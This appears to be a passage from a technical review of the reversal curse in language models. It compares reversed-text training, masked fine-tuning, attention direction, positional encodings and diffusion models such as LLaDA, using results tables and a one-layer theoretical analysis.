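Differences in vocabulary may explain why word reversal scored 95.8% on two-word names while token reversal scored zero on a similar task. Golovneva and colleagues built their names from 100 words for each position, so training on many other pairs could teach the model to start an answer with a given word. In Kitouni and colleagues' task, each key has its own tokens, so training on one key helps little with another.

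### Marking the reversed text

Reversed text can also teach a model false facts. In Kitouni and colleagues' task with three entities, the entity-reversed copy of "A ⇒ B ⇒ C" is "C ⇒ B ⇒ A", which looks like a valid fact but has the opposite meaning. The training text then continues "B ⇒" sometimes with C and sometimes with A, and nothing in the text indicates which is correct. This explains why the model answered with the entity from the wrong side of B 44% of the time.

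When Kitouni and colleagues put delimiter tokens around the reversed sequences, accuracy rose to 100% in both directions and the wrong-side answers disappeared. Reversed English text may not need delimiters, since "space in woman first the was" is easy to tell apart from an ordinary sentence. Golovneva and colleagues rely on this difference for word reversal and entity-preserving reversal.

### Where to cut

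The answer to a backward query can be a name, which is short and easy to find, or a long description. Golovneva and colleagues tested both by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on sentences about invented celebrities. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens of output. In each column of the table, the training sentences gave the name and description in the opposite order from the question.

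| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With entity-preserving reversal | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal doesn't help with descriptions because it keeps names intact but reverses the words of a description. Random segments can keep most or all of a description together if they are long enough. In a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, increasing the maximum segment length from 5 to 25 tokens raised the score on descriptions from 10.7% to 70.7%.

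Guo and colleagues instead use a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to cut each sentence into short units of meaning, such as "of the self-help book". The training procedure then keeps the units in their original order, reverses them or shuffles them, with equal probability. Tags mark the reversed and shuffled versions. Each sentence appears once per pass through the data, so this method doesn't double the training text.

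On the celebrity-parent pairs, the model trained on "A's father is B" now answered about 95% of backward questions correctly, up from less than 10%. Token reversal had left accuracy between 5% and 13%. On the invented celebrities, accuracy in producing a name from a description rose from 0% to 100%. On Berglund and colleagues' instructions with the answer before the question, accuracy in the backward direction rose from 3% to 87%, while accuracy in the trained direction fell from 100% to 90%.

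To test whether the cuts need to follow meaning, Guo and colleagues also split sentences into chunks with a fixed number of words. For names, five-word chunks did about as well as units of meaning (96.7% and 95.3%), but single words reached only 18.3%. On the instructions, five-word chunks reached 52%, compared with 87% for units of meaning. Splitting by meaning therefore helps with the longer answers.

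These results indicate that the model needs to predict the whole answer, in normal word order, from the clues in the question. The order of the clues seems less important. Entity-preserving reversal scrambles the description's words, but the fine-tuned models could still produce a name when the question gave the description in ordinary English.

The results also suggest that reordering helps with questions worded differently from the training text. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reordered versions of "A's father is B", none of the sentences used "child" for the relation, but the model still correctly answered 94.9% of questions of the form "Who is B's child?". A pretrained model can apparently handle a different relation word once it has been trained to recall the name.

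### Reversed text in pretraining

Fine-tuning covers only the facts in a small dataset. To test reversal on general knowledge, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text. One standard model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The reverse-trained models trained on half as much text in both directions, which took the same amount of computation. Another standard model trained on the same smaller set in the usual direction only.

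They then asked for the parents of real celebrities and for the children of those parents. The table shows how often at least one of ten sampled answers was correct.

| Pretraining | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 trillion tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| With token reversal | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| With word and entity-preserving reversal | 3.8% | 10.4% |
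| With random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The model with the best backward score was trained on reversed text that was 95% word reversal and only 5% entity-preserving reversal, because finding names is slow. Its score was still rising when training ended.

This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results. The standard models were no worse at naming the celebrity than at naming the parent, so the test showed no reversal gap in them. All the scores are low. Reversal probably improved recall of celebrities' names, but testing a larger model would better show whether it removes the curse for real facts.

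Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that reversed training text may distort a model's statistics of ordinary language. Golovneva and colleagues' models showed little sign of this on nine standard benchmarks. The model trained on random segments averaged 48.8%, compared with 47.5% for the standard model trained on the same text and 49.4% for a standard model trained on twice as much text. So reversal may be useful when text is scarce, but new text was slightly better for the same amount of computation. The results don't rule out harm to stronger models, because the models tested were weak. They all scored between 25% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, which is close to guessing.

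### Generalization or more data?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object that methods such as reordering "circumvent the problem and reduce generalization demands on models". If the training text contains B followed by A, the model has trained on the order that the backward query tests, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can reverse a fact learned in only one order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* also objects to the assumption that a model must train on each direction it will need, and proposes a remedy that adds no reversed facts.

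The objection seems right, but it is consistent with prediction order being the cause. If models fail because they are never trained to predict A from B, adding that training should fix the failure, and it does. The objection applies equally to any-order training, which trains the same prediction without rewriting the text.

One of Golovneva and colleagues' own results supports it. They took a model pretrained on a trillion tokens in both directions, using word and entity-preserving reversal, and fine-tuned it on sentences about invented celebrities in ordinary order only. In the backward direction, it scored 0.0% when asked for names and 0.3% when asked for descriptions. When the fine-tuning data also included entity-reversed copies of the sentences, the same pretrained model produced the right name 78.3% of the time.

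## Is the cause the tokens predicted or the direction of attention?

Reordering the text shows that a model with causal attention can answer backward queries if its training text has B before A. Bidirectional attention might still be a remedy by itself. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) took this view, attributing BERT's ability to reverse facts to its bidirectional structure, which lets training update the name and the description together.

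Two kinds of training can distinguish the explanations. If the prediction targets matter, a model with causal attention should succeed when it is trained to recall A with B already in its input, and a model with bidirectional attention should fail if it never has to predict A. If the direction of attention matters, the causal model should fail and the bidirectional model should succeed.

### Filling blanks

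GLM is a model family trained to fill blanks that also supports next-token prediction. To fill a blank, it reads the text with the missing passage using bidirectional attention, then writes the missing words from left to right. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned the same GLM models with each objective on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, with the name first in every training sentence. They also developed BICO, which gives Llama models training similar to blank filling. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent.

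| Model | Fine-tuning | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| | Blank filling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion | Next-token prediction | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| | Blank filling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama, 7 billion | Next-token prediction | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| | BICO | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion | Next-token prediction | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| | BICO | 66.0 | 71.7 |

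Each GLM model has the same network and pretraining under both objectives, so neither can explain the difference. Even after pretraining on blanks, GLM couldn't reverse new facts it learned by next-token prediction. But blank filling both makes the name a prediction target and lets the model use the words after it, so this comparison doesn't show which change matters.

BICO also changes both the tokens predicted and the direction of attention. During training, it lets Llama's tokens attend in both directions. Llama's attention depends on the distance between two tokens, and in pretraining no token attended to a later one, so BICO treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. It replaces 15% of the tokens with padding, which the other tokens can't attend to, and trains the model to predict the originals. By default, half of the training steps use ordinary next-token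 prediction, because models trained without it had trouble ending their answers.

Lv and colleagues switched Llama back to causal attention for the test and had it generate text from left to right. So a model doesn't need bidirectional attention while it answers a backward query, though that attention may help during training.

A masking rate of 15% rarely hides a whole name, so the Llama models probably learned mostly from names with some tokens still visible. Lv and colleagues found similar results at rates from 15% to 45%, and hiding runs of neighboring tokens made no clear difference.

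Neither blank filling nor BICO helped when the description came before the name in training and the question asked for the description. Backward accuracy was at most 1.7% for all four models. Lv and colleagues suggest that models have learned in pretraining to associate one name with many possible descriptions. The length of the descriptions may also contribute, at least for BICO, because with 15% of the tokens hidden, a model can usually restore a missing word from the rest of the description without using the name. BICO did raise the probability of the correct description, but not by enough for the model to produce it.

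The gains outside this dataset were small. When Llama-7B was trained on ordinary math problems, BICO raised its accuracy on reversed versions from 5.3% to 6.5%. When the training data was 100 Chinese-to-English translations, BICO raised accuracy from English to Chinese from 63% to 69%, a difference of six phrases. Also, the math questions test reasoning about a problem in the prompt rather than recall of a fact.

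### A masked copy in the prompt

To get the benefit of masking without changing the attention, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, put the blanks in the prompt. The model receives a copy of a passage with some tokens hidden and an instruction to restore it, and then has to write the complete passage. If x̃ is the masked copy and the passage has T tokens, the loss is essentially

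$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Apart from the averaging, the only difference from ordinary next-token prediction is x̃, the copy of the passage with some tokens hidden. When the copy is "____ was the first woman in space", the model is trained on the backward prediction, from the description to the name, while attending only to earlier tokens. The share of hidden tokens varies between 5% and 95%, so the model is trained on many different predictions from the same passage.

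Pan and colleagues fine-tuned four left-to-right models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared them with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model with bidirectional attention. The training data were 60 statements about the celebrities used by Berglund and colleagues, biographies of 100 invented people, and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. The table shows backward scores in percent for the 8-billion-parameter models, trained without paraphrases.

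| Backward question | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, masked copy | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name from description | 0.0 | 94.9 | 91.3 |
| Description from name | 2.7 | 92.3 | 79.0 |
| Name from three biographical facts | 0.2 | 59.8 | 69.6 |
| Wikipedia events | 28.2 | 93.0 | 77.8 |

The other three left-to-right models improved similarly with masked copies. They scored between 90% and 93% at producing names from descriptions, compared with at most 8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

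These figures are somewhat generous. Each is the share of the correct answer's words that appear anywhere in the model's output, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. Pan and colleagues also report each model's score from the point in training when it did best on the test questions. But neither choice could produce a difference of 90 points, and both also applied to the models with ordinary fine-tuning.

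The comparison with LLaDA suggests that causal attention hurts performance only a little. Llama did better than LLaDA on three of the four tasks and worse on the biographies. The two models are about the same size but were pretrained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bidirectional attention.

Masked copies also worked for descriptions, where BICO had failed. The higher masking rates may explain this, since the model has few clues except the name when most of a description is hidden. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Lv and colleagues required an exact match.

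Two control experiments show that the masked copy has to include the description but not the name. When Pan and colleagues replaced the copy with random tokens, the model still had to write the name but no longer had the description in its input, and accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they left the copy unmasked, the model had the description but could copy the name from the prompt, and training failed completely.

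So the model needs practice at predicting the name when its input contains the description but not the name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results on biographies already suggested. Making the name a prediction target is not enough, since ordinary next-token prediction does that too.

Pan and colleagues' explanation is close to Berglund and colleagues' sketch, in which training a model to predict a token changes how it represents the tokens it predicts from. A masked copy puts the description among the tokens the model predicts from, so training can link the description to the name.

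Training a model to predict the name after the description is not always enough, at least in small amounts. Pan and colleagues also tried this with entity-preserving reversal, and Llama then scored only 12.5% when asked for names from descriptions. Golovneva and colleagues had reported 89.7% for the same method with an older Llama model. The lack of paraphrases may explain the poor result, because a reversed sentence is the same every time the model sees it, while masking changes the passage each time.

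The method has a cost. Each example contains the passage twice, so a training step takes about twice as much computation.

### Attention without prediction

Masked copies show that causal attention doesn't prevent reversal. Testing whether bidirectional attention is enough to produce it requires a model that can attend to the name from every position but never has to predict it. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained one when they compared next-token prediction with two kinds of masked training.

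Their four datasets differ in how much the facts resemble ordinary language:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | Three-token facts built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations |
| Nonsense Entities | 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" |
| Fictional Celebrity | Berglund and colleagues' names and descriptions |
| Semantic Structure | A hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, such as "gruds" as a type of "abmes" |

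In Simple Reversal, the training data contained 19,800 of the 20,000 facts in both orders. The other 200 appeared only with A first, and the models were tested on backward queries about them. Models trained with next-token prediction had near-zero accuracy on these queries, even though 99% of the facts had appeared in both orders. The other datasets had a smaller share of reversed examples. In Nonsense Entities, the training data included reversed versions of only 40% of the forward sentences.

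As reported above, both kinds of masked training did much better. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training on the three datasets where this test was well defined, this time never masking A, though the relation and B could still be masked. Backward accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, both for the bidirectional models and for the causal models trained with masked copies. On Simple Reversal, both had previously been at or near 100%.

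The bidirectional models' result is the clearest evidence against attention as the cause. Their attention was unchanged, and they could use A whenever they predicted B or the relation. They lacked only training in predicting A. The causal models still had to write A as part of the complete sentence, so A remained in their loss, but they could copy it from the prompt. Their failure therefore matches Pan and colleagues' control with a complete copy.

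Coda-Forno and colleagues also removed the other entity from the prediction targets. They trained a bidirectional model on sentences with A first, sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B. They then tested whether it could predict B from A, in the same order as the training sentences. Accuracy was 0%, although B had been visible in every example. This seems more telling than another failed reversal because the word order hadn't changed. A model can fail in the forward direction too if its training never requires it to produce the answer.

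Bidirectional attention might have helped merely by making the model associate A with B, regardless of the stated relation between them. To check this, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the successful models false statements to complete. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had only linked the two words might complete "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp". The models never did this on either the nonsense words or Simple Reversal.

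### Hiding one entity or both

On Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues varied which of the three tokens they hid. For the causal model, hiding A was nearly enough to produce correct backward answers. Every version that sometimes hid A got some right, and every version that never hid it scored 0%. For the bidirectional model, hiding A alone didn't reliably work, and only the version that hid both A and B succeeded consistently.

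This difference may come from the training examples rather than the kind of attention. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' illustration of the causal model's training, the masked copies appear alongside the plain sentence "A > B", where ">" stands for the relation. The model predicts B from A in that sentence even if no copy ever hides B. A bidirectional model practises predicting B only when B is hidden. If this is the explanation, both models succeed when they have to predict each entity from the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues don't test it, and it wouldn't explain why practice at predicting B helps a model recall A.

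The differences in accuracy between the two kinds of model are also hard to interpret, because BERT and Gemma differ in size and pretraining as well as in attention. The Gemma model trained with masked copies had already learned to follow instructions, while the one trained by ordinary next-token prediction had not. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained every model from scratch only on Simple Reversal, where the bidirectional and causal models were nearly equal in accuracy.

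The ablations don't have this weakness, because each compares two versions of the same model. Together with Pan and colleagues' results, they show that bidirectional attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for reversal. In these experiments, a model could answer a backward query only if its training had required it to recall A while it could attend to B. The direction of attention matters mainly because it determines whether the model can attend to B when predicting A, and putting B earlier in the input also makes this possible.

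This condition may not hold for every kind of training, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* reports reversal in left-to-right models trained without any reversed facts. It also doesn't fully explain the successes of masked training, because filling the blank in "____ is B" is a different task from completing "B is ____", as Jeon and colleagues point out.

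## How does a masked model carry a fact over to the reversed sentence?

Masked training on "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" teaches a model to fill in a blank before the description, but the backward query, "The first woman in space was ___", puts the blank after it. If a fact appears in only one order, the masked loss has no term for predicting the name from a description that precedes it, just as the next-token loss has no term for predicting the name from a description that follows it. If missing terms alone explained the reversal curse, masked models would fail too.

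Jeon and colleagues conclude that random masking is only part of the explanation. They argue that a masked model can reuse what it learned from the first blank because its attention is bidirectional and its way of encoding positions doesn't alter what it has stored about each token. They prove parts of this for a model with one attention layer, then look for signs of it in larger models.

### A stored term and an attention weight

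In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The model compares the blank's query with every token's key to get an attention score for each token, and converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to score every possible answer.

In many recent models, position affects only the comparison of queries with keys. The value of "space" is then the same at the start of a sentence as at the end. This lets Jeon and colleagues multiply the embedding, value and output matrices into one table, Y, in which $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B in the input supports A as the answer. (Zhu and colleagues' table had the input first, while this one has the output first.) If $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention that the blank at position i pays to the token $x_k$ at position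 k, the score of A is

$$z_A = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y_{A,x_k}.$$

A token B at position j therefore contributes $\alpha_{i,j}Y_{A,B}$. Moving B to the other side of the blank changes the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ but not the stored term $Y_{A,B}$.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Stored term |
|---|---|---|
| "A is ____" | B | $Y_{B,A}$ |
| "____ is B" | A | $Y_{A,B}$ |
| "B is ____" | A | $Y_{A,B}$ |

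Left-to-right training on "A is B" covers only the first prompt. It raises $Y_{B,A}$ without changing $Y_{A,B}$, as Zhu and colleagues proved. Masked training covers the first two prompts, and the third uses the same stored term as the second.

### What one training step does

Suppose the model has to restore A in "____ is B", and let α be the attention it pays to B. The derivatives of the loss are

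$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} = -\alpha\,(1-p(A)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,B}} = \alpha\,p(C) \quad \text{for } C \neq A.$$

A step of gradient descent on the table therefore raises B's support for A and lowers its support for every other answer. The attention weight affects the size of these changes but not their direction.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers, the blank's attention weight on B is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. One training step raises $Y_{A,B}$ by about 0.25. If the blank in "B is ____" has an attention weight of 0.3 on B, B's contribution to A's score there rises by about 0.075, even though the model hasn't trained on that prompt.

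Jeon and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a small learning rate η, a step on the forward loss changes the reverse loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{rev}}, \nabla L_{\text{fwd}} \rangle,$$

where "forward" means the prompt "____ is B" and "reverse" means "B is ____". The inner product is positive if the two losses favor similar changes to the weights. Let $p_C$ and $q_C$ be the probabilities of an answer C in the forward and reverse prompts, and let α and α′ be the attention that B receives in each. For the column of Y that belongs to B, the inner product is then

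$$\alpha\,\alpha'\Big[(1-p_A)(1-q_A) + \sum_{C \neq A} p_C\,q_C\Big].$$

Since this is always positive, changing B's column to reduce the forward loss also reduces the reverse loss. In the example, the reverse loss starts at 6.9 and falls by about 0.075.

The proof covers only this column. Training also changes the queries and keys, which could reduce the attention B receives in the reversed sentence. The transfer also weakens as the model learns the forward prompt. If the probability of A is 0.99 in the forward prompt but only 0.3 in the reverse one, the expression in square brackets is at most 0.014, compared with about 1 at the start. A reverse prediction that has fallen behind the forward one may then take a very long time to catch up.

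### Attention on the other side of the blank

The stored term helps only if the blank still attends to B after the reversal. Jeon and colleagues analyze this for rotary position encoding (RoPE), which LLaDA uses, as does Dream, another masked diffusion model. RoPE splits the D numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair s turns by

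$$\theta_s = 10000^{-2(s-1)/D}$$

radians per position. The first pair therefore turns by a full radian with each token, while the last turns by only about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

If B moves from Δ positions to the right of the blank to Δ positions to the left, the rotation of pair s changes by 2Δθₛ. This matters a lot for the fast pairs and very little for the slow ones. Let S_fwd and S_rev be B's attention scores on the two sides. The theorem gives a lower bound on their expected correlation:

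$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Corr}(S_{\text{fwd}}, S_{\text{rev}})\big] \ge \frac{2}{D}\sum_{s=1}^{D/2}\cos(2\Delta\theta_s).$$

A positive correlation means that a token that scores high on one side of the blank tends to score high on the other. With only two pairs and a distance of one token, the cosines are −0.42 and 1.00, so the bound is 0.29. For D between 64 and 256, the bound stays above 0.33 at every distance up to 50 tokens, because at least half of the pairs change by no more than about one radian. Numerical estimates also stay positive for unequal distances of up to 30 tokens on either side.

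The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The numbers in the blank's query must follow a normal distribution, and B's key must vary independently in each pair, with the same total variance. Within each pair, the key must also vary at least as much along the query's direction as at right angles to it. Jeon and colleagues call these assumptions an idealization. They checked the last assumption in nine trained one-layer models and found that it held for only about 56% of pairs.

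They also prove a result under weaker assumptions, but the sign of the correlation in that result depends on what the model has learned. The theorem therefore makes a positive correlation plausible but does not guarantee it in a trained model. Direct measurements are better evidence. In the one-layer models, the two scores were strongly correlated at every distance tested.

These assumptions are unnecessary with ALiBi, another way of encoding positions. ALiBi leaves the comparison of query and key unchanged and adds to each attention score a number that depends only on the relative position of the two tokens. B's scores on the two sides differ by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1.

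### Letters and zeros

The one-layer experiments use the letter task described earlier, in which a lowercase letter always comes before its uppercase partner in training. On reversed queries, the masked model scored 34% to 56% with RoPE, and the left-to-right model scored 0%. Jeon and colleagues also measured the gradients of the masked model's forward and reverse losses over all of its weights. The two gradients stayed positively aligned, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

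The reversed test requires both models to predict a letter where they had learned to predict a zero. The rest of each sequence consists of zeros, so in training a blank to the right of an uppercase letter always stood for a zero. The left-to-right model's score of 0% may therefore partly reflect this learned zero prediction, in addition to a failure to learn the correct letter.

Lack of attention doesn't explain the masked model's errors. In every reversed query in a separate check, the blank attended more to the uppercase letter than to any other token. The median weight was 0.59 for sequences of ten tokens, 0.83 for 20 and 0.57 for 30. But A is the model's top answer only if its score beats that of every competitor C, and the difference between the two scores is

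$$z_A - z_C = \alpha_{i,j}\,(Y_{A,B} - Y_{C,B}) + \sum_{k \neq j}\alpha_{i,k}\,(Y_{A,x_k} - Y_{C,x_k}).$$

The second part comes from the rest of the sequence and can outweigh the evidence from B. B's support for A may also be too weak. Training on the zeros could contribute to both problems, because restoring a zero while the uppercase letter is visible also strengthens that letter's support for "zero".

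Jeon and colleagues tested the role of position by changing only the positional encoding. The third method they compared, learned absolute embeddings, adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding. Accuracy on forward queries was above 97% with every encoding, but accuracy on reversed queries varied widely.

| Sequence length | Absolute embeddings | RoPE | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
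| 20 tokens | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

The order matches the theory. Absolute embeddings make a token's value depend on its position, so no single stored term contains B's whole contribution. RoPE changes the attention scores but not the values, and ALiBi changes the scores only by a constant.

The result for absolute embeddings is hard to interpret, however, because they affect the queries and keys as well as the values. Training had already placed uppercase letters in almost every position used in the test, and a letter in a given position has the same value whichever side the blank is on. The low accuracy could therefore come mainly from attention rather than storage.

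ALiBi gives the model few ways to treat a clue on the left differently from one on the right. This helps when every reversed query has the same answer as the forward one, but it could be harmful for "Alice likes Bob", where swapping the names changes the meaning. ALiBi's near-perfect score therefore doesn't make it a better encoding in general, and Jeon and colleagues likewise warn against using their test to rank encodings for other tasks.

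### Signs of the same mechanism in large models

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA and the 7-billion-parameter Dream on sentences about parents and children in one order only. From a sentence such as "Alice's child is Bob", they formed the prompts "____'s child is Bob" and "Bob's parent is ____". The answer to both is "Alice", but the blank comes before "Bob" in the first prompt and after it in the second.

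The attention scores for the two prompts were positively correlated, and so were the directions of their gradients. During fine-tuning on the forward sentences, the probability of the correct answer to the reversed prompt rose steadily, though in LLaDA it stayed below the probability for the forward prompt. Dream showed the same pattern less clearly, possibly because its developers started from a left-to-right model.

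These measurements fit the theory but are a fairly weak test of it. Both prompts have the same clue and the same answer, so training on one might help with the other in many kinds of network. A comparison with prompts that share only the answer would be more informative. In addition, the dataset comes from Berglund and colleagues' work on real celebrities, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of these facts in the opposite order.

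Large models also recall facts through parts of the network that the one-layer theory leaves out. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, disrupted the name of a fact's subject in the input, then restored the model's internal states to see which ones brought back the answer. In the masked models LLaDA and Dream, one important site was at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Left-to-right models had the same site, but recall was more spread out in the masked models.

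Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA's first attention layer adds information about the relation's wording to the position of the visible entity. The next eight MLP layers use this combination to look up the fact. Restoring the first attention layer and these MLP layers brought back about 94% of the lost probability. The same thing happened when the object was visible and the subject hidden, so the model can start a lookup from either entity.

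In the one-layer theory, B supports A by the same amount whatever the relation. But if B is Bob, who is Alice's child and Carol's boss, a model needs to combine B with the relation to predict the right name. A theory of deep models would need to explain how this combination carries over from "____'s child is Bob" to "Bob's parent is ____", where the relation word also changes.

### Separate entries for the two directions

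Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether models that pass reversal tests represent a fact once, in a form that works in both directions. They compared the prompts "A > ____" and "B < ____", where "<" is the inverse of ">". For 20 facts, they recorded MLP-layer activity for each prompt at the point where the model produces its answer, then measured the cosine distance between the two recordings. This distance is 0 if two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

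The forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart in bidirectional models with masked training and in causal models trained with masked copies. In the bidirectional models, the reverse version was about as far from the forward version as an unrelated fact was.

The distance alone is weak evidence of separate storage. At the point of measurement, the model is about to produce B for one prompt and A for the other, so its activity would probably differ even if both answers came from a single stored fact.

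The representations of the two versions could also be far apart but linked by a regular transformation. In some networks, the difference between the representations of "king" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "woman". To look for a similar pattern, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the representation of each reversed fact from that of the original. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from those between two different facts.

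For the causal models, the probe couldn't distinguish a reversal from a pair of unrelated facts. For the bidirectional models, it mainly confused a reversal with two facts that share the same A. Reversal had no distinctive linear pattern in either case, which suggests that the models learn a separate entry for each direction.

The details are less clear. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from the distances that the causal models group facts by subject more strongly, but conclude from the probes that the bidirectional models do. They also note that a linear probe can't exclude a nonlinear rule for reversing facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes a more general limit of probes, which can detect information in a model's representations but explain little about how it affects the model's predictions.

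### Why both findings can be true

The two studies' findings, that forward training helps with reversed prompts and that the two directions are separate, are compatible because the studies compare different things. Jeon and colleagues compare two ways of getting A from B, with the blank before B or after it. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare getting B from A with getting A from B. In the one-layer theory, the first comparison involves one stored term, $Y_{A,B}$, while the second involves both $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$, which can change independently. A masked model could therefore learn each fact twice, once in each direction, and use what it learned about getting A from B whether the blank comes before or after B.

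Fact-editing experiments give more direct support, because researchers change the weights and then check the answers. Guo, Mao and Guo edited weights in the early MLP layers so that models would give a new object, B, for a subject, A. Some edits also taught the models to fill in A in the original sentence when A was hidden and B was visible. The table shows accuracy on questions that give B and require A. The first row shows the models' preferences before any edit.

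| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| B from A only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, with varied masks | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The edit from A to B succeeded about 95% of the time in its own direction but made almost no difference to the backward questions, as expected if the directions have separate entries. Adding the edit from B to A helped a lot, even though its blank came before B and the answer to a backward question comes after B. That looks like the carry-over in the one-layer theory. Hiding some of the relation's words during the edit helped further, probably because the edit then depended less on the exact wording. The edits targeted a few layers, so ordinary training might link the two directions more closely.

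The one-layer theory explains some of Coda-Forno and colleagues' other results less well. Under the theory, training a bidirectional model to restore only A should strengthen B's support for A, but in their tests this didn't reliably produce correct backward answers. Their successful models also never answered "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp" after learning the opposite comparison, although a stored term that ignores the relation would favor "femp" there too.

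BERT did well on the backward queries about invented celebrities, even though it uses absolute position embeddings, which transferred worst in the letter task. Unlike the one-layer models, BERT had many layers, extensive pretraining and training data with other facts in both orders. Any of these might have helped it learn to use a clue on either side of the blank, so position-independent values may help with reversal without being necessary for it.

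## Do large diffusion language models still fail at reversal?

If prediction order were the whole cause of the reversal curse, a large model trained in every order should answer backward queries about as well as forward ones. Masked diffusion models are the natural test of this because they are trained with an any-order loss and some are as large as ordinary language models. The published results seem to conflict. Some papers report that these models overcome the curse, while another reports that they still show it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers taught the models the facts.

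### Invented celebrities again

In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' sentences about invented celebrities. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent for questions that follow the order of the training sentences and those that reverse it. The GPT-3 and Llama-2 scores come from earlier papers.

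| Model | Name, same order | Name, reversed | Description, same order | Description, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 97 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| T5, 3 billion | 100 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Diffusion model, 1.1 billion | 97 | 92 | 49 | 37 |

Under reversal, the diffusion model's score fell by 5 points on names and 12 on descriptions, while the other models' scores fell to zero. The models differed in size and training, but the differences favored the left-to-right models. Llama-2 had over ten times as many parameters as the diffusion model, about ten times as much training data and about a hundred times as much computation. The comparison lacks a left-to-right model of the same size and pretraining. Nie and colleagues trained such models for other tests but don't report reversal scores for them.

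T5 is an encoder-decoder that processes its input with bidirectional attention and generates its output from left to right. If it was fine-tuned in the usual way, with the first part of each sentence as input and the rest as output, it was never trained to predict the entity that came first. Its zero scores would then be another case where bidirectional attention did not help without the right prediction target.

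The diffusion model also had some help from a technique called guidance, which favors answers that depend on the question. The model scores each answer twice, once with the question c visible and once with a row of blanks m in its place, and combines the two:

$$\tilde p(\text{answer}) \propto \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid c)^{1+w}}{p(\text{answer} \mid m)^{w}}.$$

Suppose two names are equally likely given the question, but one is ten times as likely as the other when the question is blank. Guidance with w = 0.8, the value used here, makes the rarer name about six times as likely as the common one. Without guidance, accuracy on reversed questions was 85% for names and 28% for descriptions, so guidance explains only a small part of the result.

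### The previous line of a poem

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. The reversal test used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, a model had to produce the next line or the previous one, without any fine-tuning for the task.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
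|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 |

Later figures for LLaDA are slightly higher, at 51.8% and 45.6%, with almost the same difference.

In one example, the models had to give the line before "yet voices are heard" in a poem by Wang Wei. LLaDA correctly answered "in the empty hills, no one is seen", while GPT-4o gave a line from a different poem.

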